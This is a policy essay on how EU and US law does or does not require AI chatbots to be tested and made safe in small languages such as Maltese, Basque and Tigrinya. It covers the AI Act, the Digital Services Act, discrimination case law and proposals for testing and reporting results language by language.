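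The new ban on sexual images comes closer than any other rule now in force to requiring a minimum of protection in every language. It covers systems built to make such images and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them because the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and providers have to allow for foreseeable ways of getting round them. Asking in another language is one such way, and it takes no technical skill. A company whose image generator refused such requests in English but reliably accepted them in Maltese would probably be breaking the law, even though the ban doesn't mention language.

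The company might reply that nobody knows how to do better in Maltese. That probably wouldn't be enough, because safeguards must both match the state of the art and demonstrably work. But the ban covers only two kinds of harm, and it wouldn't help any of the three people with their questions.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI helps them a little. The European Commission describes it as a duty to inform people explicitly, and a notice in English doesn't inform someone who reads only Tigrinya. The duty is naturally read as requiring a notice in the language of the conversation, but it doesn't cover the quality of the advice that follows.

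### High-risk systems

The postponed rules would do more. Suppose the Basque health service buys a version of the chatbot that decides which emergency patients should see a doctor first, based on their descriptions of their symptoms. Five articles of the Act are relevant to how well it must handle Basque, although none of them mentions language.

*Article 10*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, sets out the rule on data. Training and test data must be "sufficiently representative", suit the groups of people the system is meant for, and reflect the geographical setting where people will use it. A company that tested a system for Bilbao only in Spanish would have trouble meeting this standard. Companies must also look for gaps in their data and for biases that could affect people's health.

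However, the requirement covers only the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. Osborne Clarke's text shows that promotional and sales statements count toward the definition. A provider whose brochure advertises Basque therefore needs suitable Basque data, while one that says its system is for Spanish only can probably leave Basque out.

The risk management duties in Article 9 partly close this loophole. Providers must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, which includes uses they didn't intend but could have predicted, such as a patient in a Bilbao hospital describing chest pain in Basque. But the duty to adopt protective measures applies mainly to the risks of intended use, so the company might satisfy the article by warning the hospital that the system doesn't work in Basque.

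Another weakness is that an overall average can hide poor results in one language. Providers choose the measures and thresholds for their own tests, as long as these suit the system's purpose. Suppose 95 percent of patients write in Spanish and the rest in Basque, and the system sorts 98 percent of the Spanish speakers correctly but only 60 percent of the Basque speakers. It sorts 96.1 percent of all patients correctly, so it would pass a 95 percent threshold.

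Article 15 requires the company to declare the system's accuracy, but a single figure might be enough. It also requires the system to perform consistently throughout its lifetime, but not across groups of people. Article 13 requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The Commission has to issue guidelines on these articles, so it could fix much of this without a new law by explaining that separate figures are appropriate wherever a system serves speakers of several languages.

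Privacy doesn't justify failing to test a model in different languages, because a company can send it test prompts in Tigrinya without knowing anybody's ethnic origin. The Omnibus does let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. For most systems outside the high-risk category, it adds that this permission creates no duty to look for bias.

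Under Article 27, public bodies such as the hospital must themselves assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must list the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks they face, and the arrangements for complaints. This could be the most useful provision for Tigrinya speakers, because it depends on who comes to the hospital, not on which users the company had in mind. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examine such assessments with attention to intersectionality, the way several disadvantages combine. A pregnant asylum seeker who speaks only Tigrinya may face a danger that an assessor would miss by considering women and migrants separately.

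The article doesn't expressly forbid a hospital to use a system that does badly in the assessment, and the hospital depends on the system's supplier for much of the information. National governments may be able to add to the article's requirements. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum for public bodies, while the duties of companies that supply high-risk systems are the same throughout the EU. On this reading, Malta could require its hospitals to test such systems in Maltese before using them, but it couldn't add a Maltese test to the Act's conditions for selling them.

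Separate rules govern the language of documents. The instructions must be comprehensible to the hospital, and national authorities can ask for documents in an official language they understand. A company could comply with both rules by supplying a clear Maltese manual for a system that can't understand patients who speak Maltese.

### The models underneath

The three people in the example use the chatbot at home for general questions, so it isn't a high-risk system. The rules that matter most for them apply to the chatbot's underlying model, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

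Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose AI model must keep records of its tests for the authorities and tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless their models pose systemic risks. A firm in Valletta that builds a pharmacy app on a non-exempt model should therefore learn of any serious weakness in Maltese that the developer has found. But a developer that has never tested its model in Maltese may have nothing to tell, and a duty to disclose known weaknesses can discourage it from looking for them.

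The public sees much less. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template has a field for the languages in that content. A Maltese speaker could learn from the summary that a model was trained on Maltese text, but not whether it gives safe advice in Maltese.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold now under review. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of such models to test them with deliberate attempts to cause misbehavior, reduce any systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, and those that don't follow it must show compliance another way.

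The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to highly capable models and can spread at scale. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

The code names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that refuses to help with such a weapon in English but helps in Maltese still poses the first of these risks, so weaker protection in Maltese matters under these rules.

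The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a principle of assessing risks in context. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the chapter's testing requirement: tests must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which people will use it. Anyone can translate a prompt into Maltese with free software, so a developer that tests only in English underestimates even the least skilled misuser. A developer could dispute that the requirement covers other languages, because the summary's examples of test methods include computing power, tools and the wording of prompts, but not language.

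Dangerous advice about a fever is a harder case. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers that sign the code must also look for other risks to public health and fundamental rights. The company could object that only about one in 900 people in the EU speaks Maltese, so even a bad failure would hardly affect the EU market. It could add that the risk isn't specific to highly capable models, because it comes from the model's poor Maltese, and a weaker model would give even worse advice.

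More people are affected if regulators count everyone who uses the model, or any app built on it, in a poorly protected language. The point about weaker models is also incomplete, because how well a model writes affects whether people trust its advice. The father would have distrusted an old model that wrote broken Maltese, but a new one may write well enough for him to believe a wrong dose. However, the European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, so a case about fever advice in Maltese alone would probably fail. A case about dangerous medical advice in a dozen languages would have a better chance.

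### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from developers, get access to their models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Model access may matter more for small languages than the fines, because the Commission could send the same prompts in Maltese, Basque and Tigrinya as in English when it investigates a systemic risk, without relying on the developer's choice of languages.

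The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising most chatbots whose developer made the underlying model. The office can inspect a company's premises, bring in outside experts, and make the company's promises binding during an investigation. For example, a developer could offer to test in ten more languages, and the office could fine it for breaking that promise, whereas no government can fine a developer for breaking a voluntary summit commitment.

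However, these powers enforce only existing duties. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that people affected by an AI system may complain to a national authority. The father in Gozo could, but he would have to identify a breach. If the chatbot told him that it was an AI and then recommended a bad dose, he might not find one.

### Discrimination law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit about language than the AI Act is. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language, and Article 22 commits the Union to respecting linguistic diversity. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It therefore covers a ministry that uses the chatbot to carry out EU asylum rules, but usually not a company that offers the chatbot to the public.

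One exception is *Egenberger* (2018), in which the EU's Court of Justice let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a private employer, a church organization that wanted applicants to be Protestant. But a more specific EU law already covered religious discrimination at work. No comparable EU law prohibits language discrimination in general consumer services, so a Basque speaker would have a much weaker case against a chatbot company.

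Article 22 would help her even less. In *Kik* (2003), the same court allowed the EU's trademark office to work in only five languages and rejected the idea that citizens can always insist on their own. If an EU office can limit its languages to save money, it is hard to read the Charter as requiring private companies to serve all 24 official languages.

A claim based on ethnic origin looks more promising, because the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 binds private companies that sell goods and services to the public. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that put its meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but below two meters in other districts. The court held that such a practice can be unlawful if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification.

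The woman in Stockholm could argue that weaker safeguards in Tigrinya do the same to Eritreans. She would have to show that the disadvantage falls on an ethnic group, which doesn't follow automatically from the language people speak. The company could argue that the scarcity of Tigrinya data justifies the difference. That argument would be more convincing if the company had tried to get such data, and weak if a cheap translation check would have prevented the dangerous reply.

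### A law that does mention language

The EU has regulated language more directly in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks such as illegal content and harm to people's physical or mental health. Article 34 requires them to consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those of a single member state. They must also report how many people moderate content in each official language, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each.

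These duties apply to a chatbot if it counts as one of the largest platforms or search engines, or if it is built into one. Under the Omnibus, regulators examining such a chatbot under the AI Act start with the platform's own risk assessment (EUR-Lex). A company that builds its chatbot into a huge social network must therefore consider how it works in Maltese. A company that offers the same model in a small separate app has no such duty, even if the app tells the father in Gozo the same wrong dose.

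### The same chatbot in three languages

For the three people in the example, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Rule | Maltese | Basque | Tigrinya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on sexual images without consent | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Safeguards against help with weapons | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Figures on moderation, on a very large platform | Required | Not required | Not required |
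| Language in risk assessment, on a very large platform | Required | Required | Arguably required |
| Representative data for sorting emergency patients, from December 2027 | Likely in Malta | Likely in the Basque Country | Only if the provider means the system for such patients |
| Claim of ethnic discrimination against the company | Weak | Possible | Strongest of the three |

Because Maltese is an official EU language, the father's language appears in a platform's reports and his government's paperwork. But official status gives him no extra protection under the safety rules for AI models, which don't distinguish official languages from others. Basque is in much the same position under those rules. Spain asked in 2023 for Basque to become an official EU language. If the request succeeds, the platform reports will include Basque, but the AI Act's requirements for models won't change.

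The woman in Stockholm has the fewest language rights but possibly the best claim against the company. She is also the least likely to pursue it, because she would need a lawyer, proof of how the model responds to other users, and a lot of time. A regulator could find the problem by testing the chatbot in Tigrinya, without waiting for her to sue.

None of the rules clearly requires the chatbot to recognize that the teenager is in danger. If she used it on a very large platform, the company would have to consider risks to her mental health and could hardly ignore the language she writes in. If she used it in a small separate app, her protection would depend mostly on what the company had chosen to do.

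### American hospitals

The United States has taken a different approach in health care by putting the duty on whoever treats the patient. In 2024, its health department issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act that required hospitals and other providers receiving federal money to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care. If they used machine translation for critical text, a qualified human translator had to review it.

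The rule applied regardless of a language's official status, so a Tigrinya speaker in Houston had the same basic protection as a Spanish speaker. A person checked the software's output, so the protection also didn't depend on how good the software was. In the EU, a hospital that finds a risk to Tigrinya speakers under Article 27 has no such specific instruction about what to do next.

But the American rule was about translation. A chatbot that writes its own advice in Spanish isn't translating, so a hospital could argue that the review requirement didn't apply. The rule also put no duty on the chatbot's developer and didn't protect people who used a chatbot at home. Language access in the United States is also politically fragile. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked a 2000 executive order that had told federal agencies to improve access for people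 with limited English.

The two approaches could work together. A member state could require human review of critical advice in its public hospitals while the EU required developers to test the models.

### Reporting, tests and claims

The easiest rule to add would require developers to publish, for each language, the rates of unsafe replies and over-refusals, the number of prompts used, and who judged the replies. "Not tested" would be an acceptable entry. Even that entry would help a pharmacist in Valletta decide whether to recommend a chatbot, and it would cost the developer almost nothing. Developers would send detailed results on weapons only to the Commission.

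If the EU copied the platform rules and required figures only for official languages, Basque and Tigrinya would be left out. It could instead include any language with at least, for example, 50,000 speakers living in the EU. Either way, the reliability of the figures would depend on the quality of the tests used to produce them.

Minimum tests would give people more protection, and they need not be expensive. If a regulator sent 400 prompts about serious dangers in each of the 24 official languages, and two native speakers each spent five minutes on every reply, reading the 9,600 replies would take 1,600 hours. At €40 an hour, that would cost €64,000, or about €2,700 per language. Writing good prompts would add to the cost, and the tests would have to be repeated for important new models, but the total would still be small for a developer that could face a fine of €15 million.

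Governments could share the work of testing AI systems in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has already pooled its members' language skills for joint tests. A common set of tests would spare small companies the cost of writing their own.

Setting the pass mark is harder because scores vary by chance. With 400 prompts, a model whose true rate of unsafe replies is 5 percent will usually score between 3 and 7 percent. If the law set a strict ceiling of 5 percent, such a model would pass or fail largely by luck. A regulator could instead require a larger test when a model exceeds the ceiling, and fine only developers that fail again or refuse to fix the problems found. The regulator would also need to include harmless questions in its tests to catch over-refusal.

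A simpler option would be to limit what companies can claim. Regulators could let a company list Maltese as a supported language only after its model had passed a basic safety test in Maltese. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading statements about a product's main features, so regulators could start with companies that advertise a language they have never tested for safety. A company could avoid the rule by taking Maltese off its list, so the rule would work best alongside a duty to warn users in any untested language.

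The courts may add some pressure. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products without proving that the company was negligent. Courts will consider how a company presented its product and how people could be expected to use it, so a company that advertised support for Maltese would find it harder to argue that the father's question was unexpected. It is less clear whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective, because the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product.

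### If companies withdraw

Any requirement that applies separately to each language gives companies a reason to offer fewer languages. Suppose Maltese users bring a company €100,000 a year. A reporting duty that costs €5,000 wouldn't make the company drop Maltese, but a duty to test, retrain and monitor the model in Maltese for €200,000 might. Much of this cost is the same for every language, so the smallest languages are the first at risk of being dropped.

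Companies sometimes hold products back from the EU. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data-protection regulator said it hadn't received enough information. Google released Bard in the EU a month later with additional privacy measures, which shows that a company may prefer to comply when the market is large enough. Maltese speakers alone are a small market, so the example is less reassuring for the father than for a German speaker.

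Withdrawing one language is also harder than leaving a country. A model trained on the web will probably still understand some Maltese, and many people in Malta mix Maltese and English in a single message. To block Maltese, the company would have to detect it reliably, and it would block some English messages too. It would be more tempted to stop advertising support for Maltese and leave the model unchanged.

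The EU can further reduce the risk that companies drop small languages by paying for shared tests in those languages and limiting mandatory standards to grave harms. If a model fails a test in Maltese, the regulator could let the company withhold only the riskiest answers, such as drug doses, instead of withdrawing support for the language.
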